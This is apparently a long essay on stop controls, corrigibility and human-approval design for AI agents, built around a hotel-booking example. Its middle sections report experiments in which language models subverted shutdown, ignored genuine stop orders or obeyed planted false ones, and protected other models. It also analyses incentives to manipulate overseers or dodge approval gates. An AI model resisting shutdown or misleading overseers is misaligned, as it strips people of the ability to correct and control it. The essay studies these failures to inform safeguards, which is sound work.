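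Real faults are rarely this independent. If the lease service fails for 20 seconds, all 12 agents stop together, perhaps in the middle of several bookings. A lapsed lease should therefore pause an agent but not cancel its work or revoke its separate permission to release rooms and send reports. For agents that only search, a longer lease would be enough.

Larsson's draft shows how such details can change the result. A supervisor checks each agent's health every 30 seconds by default. One rule treats a single missing reply as a failure, while another requires three in a row. Under the second rule, the supervisor could take about 90 seconds to notice a dead agent. The draft also lets an agent with a poor connection rely on its certificate for up to five minutes without checking for revocation. Only minimal-risk actions may continue in that time, but the 12 agents could still take 300 of them.

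### Immediate and controlled stops

Makers of industrial machinery have faced a similar choice for decades. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The table's right-hand column applies them to agents by analogy.

| Category | Machine | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the moving parts immediately | Revoke all credentials immediately |
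| 1 | Use power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cut it | Block new effects, allow a fixed time for releases and reports, then revoke |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled halt and leave the power on | Pause the agent and leave its credentials valid |

Cutting power immediately isn't always the safest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade keeps spinning after its motor loses power, and an electric brake could stop it sooner. ISO 13850, which covers emergency stops, therefore allows either category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's risks. It doesn't allow category 2, because that leaves power available. By the same reasoning, a pause is useful on the trip but shouldn't count as an emergency stop.

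Category 1 is the better default for most agents because it leaves time for the short cleanup period that each grant should already allow, which could be 60 seconds on the trip. Category 0 is better when someone has stolen the agent's credentials, because the thief could also use those 60 seconds.

A controlled stop has to limit what the agent may finish. Under Larsson's draft, an agent that receives an order to terminate accepts no new tasks but has up to five minutes to complete its current ones. For the hotel agent, that could include paying for the room. A standard should allow only actions that bring the task to a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can wait without causing further harm. The safe state depends on how far the booking has gone:

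- **Before a hold:** the agent simply stops.
- **Room on hold:** the agent releases the room, or lets the hold lapse.
- **Charge sent, result unknown:** the agent sends nothing more, and the hotel company asks the payment company for the result.
- **Room paid for but not confirmed:** the agent obtains the hotel's confirmation, so that the traveller has either a usable room or clear grounds for a refund.

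The analogy with machines has limits. An operator can usually cut a machine's single power supply, but several companies control the trip. A stopped machine also tends to stay safe, while a paused booking can lose its room or miss its refund deadline. The confirmation of a pause should therefore include the next deadline, so that someone can act before it.

### Undoing what already happened

Stopping an agent prevents new effects but doesn't undo earlier ones. The usual remedy is compensation, a further action that offsets the first. In 1987 the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described a method for this called sagas, in which a long transaction is a series of smaller steps, each with a compensating step. If the transaction fails, the program runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

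Reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent has paid for a hotel room in Vienna and then booked a taxi to the hotel, it should cancel the taxi first. If it cancelled the room first and then crashed, the traveller would still have a taxi booked to a hotel where they had no room.

Each compensating step is also an effect, so it needs permission and can fail. A hotel agent that has lost its authority can't ask for a refund, so the task contract should name another party that can, such as the travel company.

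Some effects have no real compensation. If the hotel agent emails the traveller's passport details to the wrong hotel, it can ask the hotel to delete them, but it can't take them back. It can't recover a non-refundable payment either. Before each effect, an agent should have to state whether compensation exists, what it costs and when the option ends. A standard could then require human approval for any effect that has none.

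Payments sometimes offer a better place to stop. Many card payments have two stages, an authorisation that reserves the money and a later capture that collects it. Khan recommends treating each stage as a separate effect and requiring human approval for the one that can't be undone. The hotel agent could reserve €590 while the traveller decides, and the payment company would collect it only after the traveller approves. If the traveller says no, someone still has to release the reserved money, because the gate doesn't connect the two stages.

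A mistake is harder to undo when other agents have relied on it. If the hotel agent reported the wrong dates, the taxi agent and a restaurant agent may have booked for those dates too. *Airlock* finds that none of the frameworks' built-in controls can locate the agents that used a bad result. The action record could help if each entry listed the earlier results it relied on. An investigator could then trace the wrong dates to both bookings.

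### Resuming work

A stop may turn out to be unnecessary, so Tomašev and colleagues want every interruption mechanism to have a safe way to resume. The agent shouldn't simply continue from where it was, because the room may have gone and the price may have changed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking authority at every privileged action, especially after delays and retries. For the hotel agent, resuming could involve these steps:

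1. Check that no other pause applies. If the employer and the traveller each paused the booking, lifting one pause leaves the other in force.
2. Check that the grant is still valid, and obtain a new lease.
3. Ask the payment company about any charge whose result is unknown.
4. Check the room, the price and the dates again.
5. Ask for approval again if anything the traveller approved has changed.
6. Continue with the first step that hasn't happened.

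Skipping the third step could charge the traveller twice. A journal of completed steps, like the one the workflow engine Temporal keeps, can prevent such repeated effects. In Khan's tests, a payment made before a pause was not repeated when Temporal restarted and replayed the whole workflow. However, the journal did not stop a parallel effect from going ahead while an approval was pending.

Larsson's draft forbids an agent to resume by itself after a suspension for suspicious behaviour. The principal has to authorise the restart, and the record has to identify the human who did so. That is sensible when someone suspects an attack, but the same rule would be a burden after a short network fault. If the lease service failed for 20 seconds, a person would have to restart all 12 agents.

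A standard could let an agent resume after a lapsed lease once the agent has completed the checks above and the lease service confirms that no stop order is in force. After a stop order, the agent would have to wait for a person with the authority to lift it. If nobody decides by the deadline, the pause should become a cancellation.

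## Whether agents will accept correction, and what a standard can require

A gate can hold back a charge, but it can't make the hotel agent report honestly or keep it from talking the travel manager out of stopping it. Overseers depend on the agent's corrigibility for both.

### Four conditions for corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions for a corrigible agent:

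1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct or shut down the system, including any new agents it creates.

An agent may have reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. A hotel agent that scores points for completed bookings can't complete any after someone switches it off, so staying on helps its score. For the same reason, it may resist a change to its goals. But Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, and that one of them, such as respect for people's wishes, could favour stopping. To predict that an agent will resist, we therefore need further assumptions about its goals and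 how it weighs them.

An obvious fix is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses a stop button. Suppose the hotel agent gets 10 points for a booking and *c* points for shutting down on request, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by misleading the traveller, but it then gets only 9 points for a booking.

- Honest: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*
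- Misleading: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*

The agent gains by misleading the traveller if *c* is below 7.75. For the same loss of value, it could instead alarm the traveller and raise the chance of a press to 90%, which benefits the agent if *c* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove in general that too small a reward encourages an agent to prevent the press and too large a reward encourages it to cause one. Setting *c* to 10, the value of carrying on, removes both incentives here. But the safe range around 10 narrows as the agent loses less value by manipulating, and designers rarely know the value of carrying on exactly.

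An agent that is penalized for deception but still gains from misleading people has reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they examined met all their requirements.

### Safe interruptibility and shutdown instructability

Interruptions can also distort what an agent learns. If the traveller always interrupts the hotel agent while it is looking at hotels near the station, the agent may learn to avoid the station or to avoid being watched. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called a learning agent safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it. They showed that Q-learning, a common learning method, already has this property and that Sarsa, a related method, needs a small change to gain it. The property applies to the learning method, not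 the whole system. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, notes that it ensures neither honesty nor that an agent's successors will stop.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability, which combines three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks whenever, on the information they have, carrying on would be worse than stopping.
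- **Caution:** an immediate shutdown would do no harm on average.

They prove that an agent and a person who meet all three conditions avoid harm to the user, again on average. The definition is useful to someone drafting a standard because it separates obedience, which depends mainly on the agent, from vigilance, which depends on what the travel manager can see, and caution, which depends on whether the booking has a safe state.

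*Human Control* points out that an agent can meet the definition and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the hotel agent holds the only copy of the booking reference, a vigilant manager may decide not to stop it. A standard can prevent this by requiring the hotel company to store booking references, grants and records outside the agent. The definition also allows an agent to influence a person's mood or preferences, which a storage rule can't prevent.

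### The off-switch game

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked why an agent might want a person to decide whether its action goes ahead. In their model, the off-switch game, an agent doesn't know how much its planned action would help the person it works for. It can act at once, wait for the person to allow or stop the action, or switch itself off.

Let *u* be the action's value to the person in hundreds of euros, negative if it does harm. Acting gives *u* and switching off gives 0. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting gives *u* when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so no other choice beats waiting.

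People make mistakes, so in the model, the person approves with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β = 0.5, the person approves an action worth €100 about 88% of the time and wrongly stops it the other 12%.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) works out when the agent should still wait. Suppose the agent's belief about *u* follows a normal distribution with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ. Because the mean is positive, the agent would act if it didn't wait.

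1. Waiting gives up *u* whenever the person says no. Its advantage over acting is the average of −*u* / (1 + e^(*u*/β)).
2. That expression equals −e^(−*u*/2β) × *W*(*u*), where *W*(*u*) = *u* / (e^(*u*/2β) + e^(−*u*/2β)). *W* has the same sign as *u*, and its values at *u* and −*u* cancel out.
3. Multiplying a normal curve by e^(−*u*/2β) gives, apart from a positive constant, another normal curve with the same σ and a mean of μ − σ²/(2β).
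4. If that new mean is zero, the average of *W* is zero and the agent is indifferent. If it is below zero, waiting is better. If it is above zero, acting is better.

A mirror-image argument compares waiting with switching off when μ is negative. The agent therefore waits when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With σ = 2 and β = 0.5, the limit is 4 / 1 = 4, so the hotel agent asks the traveller unless it expects the booking to bring more than €400 of benefit or harm. If more research lowers σ to 1, the limit falls to 1, or €100. An agent that expects a benefit of slightly more than €100 then books without asking, even though it still sees an almost 16% chance that the booking will leave the traveller worse off. The limit also falls to €100 if σ stays at 2 but the agent thinks the traveller is more error-prone, with β = 2. In this model, an agent asks less as it becomes surer of its own estimate or trusts people's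 judgement less.

The result also depends on the agent having the right idea of what could be valuable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programmers' errors in the reward can remove the incentive to follow a shutdown command, because the agent no longer gets any information from the command that it treats as relevant. Testers also cannot read μ or σ from a language model. A standard should therefore base approval on the size and reversibility of an effect, never on the agent's confidence.

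### Two agents that would each wait alone

A version of the paper on Agrawal's website extends the game to two countries' AI systems, which both detect the same threat to undersea cables. The first number in each cell is system 1's payoff.

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
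| **System 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If system 2 is off, system 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. Agrawal and colleagues call such an agent individually corrigible. If both systems are on, the game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither system gains by changing only its own choice. Both can wait, or both can act. Both acting is an equilibrium because a system that waits while the other acts gets 2 instead of 3.

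Suppose system 1 thinks the other will wait with probability *p* and otherwise act. Its expected payoff is 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p* from waiting and 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p* from acting, so waiting is better only when *p* is above 1/3. Two systems that would each ask a human when alone could therefore both skip asking, because each thinks the other is unlikely to wait.

The published version has a less dramatic example, in which a company runs two advertising campaigns with one agent each. Each agent thinks its own campaign will make a small profit and the other campaign will make a small loss. If an agent waits, the marketing manager could run only the other campaign, so both agents launch without asking. That is the only equilibrium, although each agent would ask if the other were switched off.

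Agrawal and colleagues prove that, for any number of agents, this failure can't occur when the combined value of the actions is the sum of their separate values. A flight and a room are worth more together than that sum. Take σ = 1 and β = 1, which gives a limit of €50. A flight agent that expects a benefit of €40 waits. If having a room as well adds €15, the benefit rises to €55 once the agent expects the hotel agent to book, and it stops waiting. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures across many ways of combining values, but leave most of the plots to a later version. Their agents also choose simultaneously and can't communicate.

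### A signal that the other agent is waiting

A standard could let agents tell each other that they are waiting. In the cable example, a believable message would raise *p* above 1/3, and both systems would wait. But an agent's own message is weak evidence that it will wait, because a system that intends to act also gains from sending it. That system gets 4 if the other waits and only 3 if the other acts.

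The flight company's gate is a better sender than the flight agent. It could sign a statement that it is holding a particular payment and won't release it before 15:00 without a human decision. The hotel agent would then have to trust the flight company and its gate, but not the flight agent. The statement would still be unreliable if the flight agent could bypass the gate or if the company gained from a false statement. The receiver also has to check the signature, which at least one agent on the July 2026 message board apparently failed to do.

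In the advertising example, no signal would help, because the first agent gets 0.41 by launching and 0.39 by waiting even when it is certain that the other is waiting. Gates on both campaigns would solve the problem, since neither agent could launch without approval, whatever it expected the other to do. A drafter should require gates first and treat signals as an aid to coordination between companies that already have gates.

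### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi proves that no single reward can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment where an agent can shut down, tamper with its reward or cause a disaster that the reward counts as good. He instead proposes scoring the agent separately on five things, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task.

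The agent maximises a weighted sum, and the weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the safety scores. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score runs from −1 to 1. If the agent acts without approval, its first score drops from 1 to −1, and it loses 14 points. The most it could gain in return is 8 points from truthfulness, 3 from reversibility and 2 from the task, a total of 13, so it scores higher by waiting.

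A trained agent has only estimates of these scores. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the chance of a failure grows at most in proportion to the errors in the estimates and in the agent's planning. The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. In the 2025 version, the theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is how much the agent values the next step relative to the current one. One of those margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of the sum, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. With γ = 0.1, the bound also multiplies the error by 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 for a five-step task, and booking a hotel takes planning over many more steps than that.

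Nayebi's 2025 version calls the design the first implementable framework for corrigibility. A workshop version published in February 2026 instead claims a complete formal solution within the off-switch game, which is a better description.

Nayebi also proves that no test can correctly determine, for every agent in every environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. For any computer program *P*, one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if *P* finishes running. A test that worked for every agent would therefore reveal whether *P* ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

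This doesn't rule out a proof about one agent, or a check over a limited number of steps, which Nayebi shows to be practical. But test runs can miss a very rare failure, and modifying the agent makes the old result unreliable. A certificate should name the model version, the tools, the environment and the length of the test, and it should lapse when any of them changes.

### Language models and unfinished tasks

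Experiments give more direct evidence about current agents. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and was told partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Some models subverted the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

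According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) interfered with the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. A user instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than in the user's message. In one set-up, a model interfered in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

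Researchers disagree about why the models resisted shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same set-up and found that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that the original study covered one harmless task and that resistance persisted after clear instructions mainly in one of the thirteen models. He considers this far too little evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

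That is a fair objection to the larger claim, but a travel standard can be justified without settling it. The traveller loses the same €590 whether the hotel agent ignored the cancellation to survive or to finish the booking, though the cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If the problem is ambiguity, a standard can reduce it by defining a stop order that explicitly takes priority over the task and specifies what the agent must do to comply.

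### Genuine and false stop orders

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on newer models. They took recordings of agents doing programming work, cut each one off at ten different points, inserted a stop order at each point and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the order's digital signature. They tested seven models with six wordings of the order on 50 recordings from each of three sources, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests using recordings from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6% of those from the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark and 1.4% of those from real developers' sessions.

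Smaller experiments removed the signature check, and some planted false stop orders in the data the agents were reading. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Genuine order not followed, with check | Genuine order not followed, no check | False orders obeyed, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
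| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to verify stop orders, a model that stops readily for its overseer tends to stop for an impostor too. Fable 5 shows the benefit of verification most clearly. It ignored almost a quarter of genuine orders when it couldn't verify them and none when it could. The comparison isn't perfect, because the runs without verification used one cut point for each task and wording instead of ten. But it is good evidence for requiring signed stop orders that an agent can verify in one step.

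Verifying a stop order doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey it. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. In 18.5% of the failures, the model agreed to stop but chose the reply that means "postpone", which a clearer set of replies might fix. Some models also treated a warning about their remaining budget as a reason to hurry. Without a signature check, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning the model neither stopped nor refused, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them.

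Small rates of disobedience add up across a delegation chain. If each of four agents on the trip had a 3.6% chance of ignoring an order to stop, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one carried on would be about 14%. Agents may also protect one another, which is another reason to have software outside the agents forward stop orders. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, possibly because they had learned loyalty from human writing.

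Biyani and colleagues tested only programming work, and a reply of "terminate" doesn't prove that a program has ended. An agent that persuaded its overseer never to order a stop would also get a perfect score. There is less reason to worry that agents recognized the developers' sessions as tests. AI judges gave these sessions an average score of 0.79 for looking like a test, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use, while both benchmarks scored about 0.95 or more.

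### Limits in a file the agent reads

Some developers write an agent's limits in a text file. KILLSWITCH.md's *AI Agent Emergency Stop Protocol* (2026) proposes a standard format for such files. The sample file sets a cost limit of $50, allows five failures in a row and forbids actions such as sending bulk email. It also lists three responses: slowing down, pausing and notifying someone, and stopping completely. The agent reads the file when it starts.

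Engineers can review changes to such a file, and an auditor can see which limits the company intended. But KILLSWITCH.md is, by its own description, a file convention and not a library, so it contains no code to enforce the limits. If an agent reads a limit of $50 and spends $60, nothing in the convention blocks the payment. The model receives the limits as instructions in its prompt, and some models disregarded such instructions in Schlatter and colleagues' trials. An agent that can edit the folder holding the file could also change the limits.

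The same file is much more effective if the gate reads it. The gate can then add up the charges and refuse any that would take the total above $50, whether or not the agent has read the file. A standard could adopt a common format for limits, provided that software outside the agent enforces every limit on an effect and the agent has no permission to change the file. KILLSWITCH.md itself is a weak base for such a standard. Its domain name is for sale, and it gives 2 August 2026 as the date the EU AI Act's shutdown requirements for high-risk systems take effect, though the EU has postponed them.

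### Duties for the interface and for the developer

Someone drafting a standard can turn each of Soares and colleagues' four conditions into an interface requirement, but each requirement can cover only part of its condition.

| Condition | Duty a tester can check | What nobody can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown and changes | Stop orders take effect outside the agent | Whether the agent would stop if it could avoid those controls |
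| No manipulation or deception | Reports of effects come from the gate or the payment company | Whether the agent picked true facts to discourage a stop |
| Repair or report broken safety measures | Separate software tests the stop control regularly and reports faults | Whether the agent would report a fault that this software missed |
| Keep new agents correctable | Each new agent gets a register entry, a stop contact and a grant no wider than its creator's | Whether any agents exist outside the register |

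The middle column doesn't depend on the agent's goodwill, so a standard can make those duties mandatory. For the agent's own behaviour, it can require the developer to publish test results that include:

- failures on genuine orders and on false ones, because a model can do well on one by doing badly on the other
- separate results for each wording, since Qwen ignored 18.2% of plain "stop now" orders in the developers' sessions but 6.1% of all orders there
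- silent continuation, counted as a failure
- tests with other agents present, including some that appear ready to act without approval
- tests in which the agent can influence whether anyone orders a stop

The developer should repeat the tests for each new model version, on tasks like those the agent will do. Results from programming tasks are weak evidence of how an agent will behave when a hotel is about to sell its last room.

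A standard shouldn't say that an agent "shall be corrigible", because no tester could confirm it. But the standard can control what developers claim. If a developer reports that "this version stopped in 2,970 of 3,000 programming tests", someone else can check the result, and a buyer can decide whether 30 failures are too many for an agent that can spend money on a company card.

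## Designing what the human overseer sees and can do

The safety of an agent that always obeys stop orders depends on how well a person decides when to give them. A travel manager, for example, can't make that decision well without an up-to-date view of the work and enough time to think. A safety interface therefore has to specify what the overseer is shown and how often.

### When, who, what and where

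Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose taking approvals out of each agent's own program and giving them to a separate, shared service. They organise it around four questions. For the hotel payment, the answers might be:

- **When** does a person have to decide? Before any payment the hotel won't refund.
- **Who** decides? The employer's travel manager, because the employer pays.
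- **What** can that person do? Approve or reject the payment. For other actions, they might correct some information or only watch.
- **Where** does the request reach them? On their phone, because the hotel will hold the room for less than half an hour.

The hotel agent sends the service its proposed action, the relevant facts and a rubric (the criteria for the decision). The service checks whether a person must decide. If so, it finds the right person and forwards the request. Otherwise, it may answer by itself. The reply indicates whether a person or a program decided. A2A and MCP have no standard way to show this.

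With this design, an employer can apply one set of rules to every agent its staff use. But the agent can supply both the facts and the rubric, so it could describe a non-refundable room as refundable and avoid the approval. A standard should require the service to hold the rubric and get the facts from the hotel. Cheng and Cheng also suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may show that a system can safely automate them. But according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust.

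### A map of agents and pending effects

At 15:05, the travel manager's map of the trip might look like this.

| Agent | Limit | Status | Pending effect | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agent | €1,000 for the trip | Waiting for the hotel agent | None | 15:05 |
| Flight agent | €400, of which €380 spent | Finished | None | 14:40 |
| Hotel agent | €600 | Waiting for approval | €590, no refund | 15:05 |
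| Fourth company's room-search agent | Search only | Unknown | Unknown | 14:31 |

The last row needs the most care because if the map left this agent out, or showed its status from 14:31 as current, the manager would wrongly think every agent was accounted for.

The entries should come from the companies' registers and gates, not from the agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what happens in it. In a user study reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an agent's log listed three items added to a pizza order. The participant believed the log, but the shopping cart contained only two of them.

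A full map of 40 agents would be hard to read, so the screen could first show the pending effects, sorted by deadline, and any agents whose status is unknown. It could show the delegation chains on request.

Each control's label should match what it does. A button that sends a cancellation request should read "Ask the hotel to cancel", and the status should stay at "Stop requested" until the hotel confirms. A payment may not be reversible, so its button should read "Ask for a refund" instead of "Undo". A dialog that asks "Cancel the hotel?" should offer "Cancel the hotel" and "Keep the hotel" rather than "OK" and "Cancel", because "Cancel" could mean either answer.

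### An approval request for the hotel payment

A poor request might read "Charge €590?", with buttons for yes and no. A complete one would contain these fields.

| Field | Request for the hotel payment | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Charge €590 to the employer's card, payable to the hotel | The money goes to the wrong company |
| Purchase | One room in central Vienna, 9 to 12 November, in the traveller's name | Nobody notices the wrong dates |
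| Reversibility | No refund after payment | The manager assumes the traveller can cancel later |
| Reason | Cheapest of three bids | The manager has to guess why the agent chose this room |
| Evidence | Price and terms from the hotel's reservation system at 15:04, with a link | The manager has only the agent's word |
| Authority | Within the €600 room limit; leaves €30 of the trip budget | The manager approves more than the traveller allowed |
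| Requester | The hotel agent, for the travel agent, with both companies' names | An impostor's request looks the same |
| Time left | Answer by 15:20; the hold ends at 15:30 | The answer comes after the hotel has released the room |
| If nobody answers | No charge, and the agent releases the room | The manager assumes that the booking will go ahead |
| Choices | Pay €590; raise the limit and take a refundable room for €620; don't pay | The manager approves because the only alternative seems to be no room |
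| Reference | The operation number in the action record | Nobody can match the approval to the charge |

Omissions like these have caused damage elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

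The request also has to reach the manager before the action takes effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks after an irreversible action is only notifying the person. The gate should tie the manager's answer to the exact contents of the request, so that a change in the price or the refund terms requires a new answer.

Eleven fields are a lot for a phone. The amount, the refund terms and the time left should come first, with the rest below.

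### Accessibility and a common sign for stop

An overseer may be blind, unable to use a mouse or working in a second language. The W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines cover much of what these overseers need from a screen. The guidelines require that colour not be the only sign that an agent's status is unknown, that the controls work from a keyboard, and that users can extend most time limits. But an approval service can't extend the hotel's hold on a room, so it should send the approval request as early as possible, and screen-reader software should be able to read out the time left.

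Agent products don't appear to share an icon for stop. Many chatbots use a square for the button that stops a reply, and a user who sees the same square beside a hotel-booking agent may think it also stops the payment. A standard could reserve one icon for "stop all", use a different one for "pause" and always show the word next to the icon. ISO 9186 describes ways to test whether people understand such symbols. The words also need an agreed translation in each language, or "pause" and "stop" could end up with the same label.

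### Fifteen seconds per decision

Suppose the travel manager oversees 40 agents for different travellers, and each agent asks for six decisions an hour. That makes 240 requests an hour, which leaves the manager 15 seconds for each. If reading a complete request takes a minute, reading them all would take four people working without a break.

Control rooms in refineries and chemical plants have a similar problem with alarms. The two best-known guides are Publication 191 from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) and the US standard ISA-18.2. The table compares the travel manager's load with the guides' figures, as reported by ABB, Chemical Engineering and IChemE.

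| | Per ten minutes | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Target in normal operation | Under 1 | Under 6 |
| Most that one operator can manage in the long run | 2 | 12 |
| Alarm flood, which the operator can't manage | More than 10 | More than 60 |
| 40 agents | 40 | 240 |

One overseer could handle two of these agents at the manageable limit of 12 requests an hour. For one overseer to handle all 40 within that limit, each agent could ask only once every 3 hours and 20 minutes.

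The alarm figures come largely from the experience of companies on the drafting committees, and many plants miss them. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operators' consoles met the target and about another quarter stayed within the manageable limit. A drafter should cite the fourth edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

Ignored alarms can have serious consequences. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, operators at an Australian gas plant got 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. In September 1998, explosions there killed two people.

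An alarm means that something is wrong, but most approval requests are for legitimate actions, so an overseer can more easily stop looking for the bad ones. However, unlike a rising pressure, a payment can be held until the overseer responds. The alarm limits are therefore an unproven starting point for agents.

The average also doesn't show sudden peaks. ABB's target is fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. If snow closes Vienna airport, all 40 agents may ask for new bookings at once, so the service should group requests that share a cause.

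### How people respond to requests

Approvals become less reliable when people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias) or see so many requests that they stop paying attention (approval fatigue).

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry each used one of three designs to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

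| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model reviews every action and passes some to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Of the people with rules who were asked about the lounge pass, 61% approved it, compared with 32% of those who decided on every action. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

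The people who decided on every request spent about eight seconds on each, so answering one every 15 seconds is feasible. But they still let through two in five of the unrequested actions. The money wasn't real, which may have made people more relaxed. The gap between rules and automated review was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Developers approve even more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. According to a second-hand account by Hyrax, people in an Anthropic test blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while an automated classifier blocked 937. People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The travel manager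 would reach 50 requests in 12.5 minutes. Anthropic sells the automated alternative, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

Better explanations may not solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The evidence field in an approval request should therefore link to the hotel's own terms instead of describing how carefully the agent searched.

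Oversight can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page, which might include a hotel's cancellation terms.

### Six ways to reduce the load

Asking an overseer for approval less often can make them more effective. Suppose 10 of the 240 hourly requests are wrong. A tired manager who catches 5% of them stops one every two hours. If a filter passes on only 12 requests an hour, including 8 of the wrong ones, and the manager catches half of those 8, the manager stops four an hour. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a model of reviewer fatigue, in which sending people more requests can lead to worse outcomes. The paper doesn't test the model on human reviewers.

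Each way of reducing the number has its own weakness.

| Remedy | Use for the 40 agents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Ask only about effects that are large or hard to reverse | The system puts an action in the wrong tier |
| Batching | Present one trip's bookings as a single plan | A bad booking goes unnoticed among good ones |
| Sampling | Check 5% of small charges afterwards | Most mistakes escape, and the rest have already happened |
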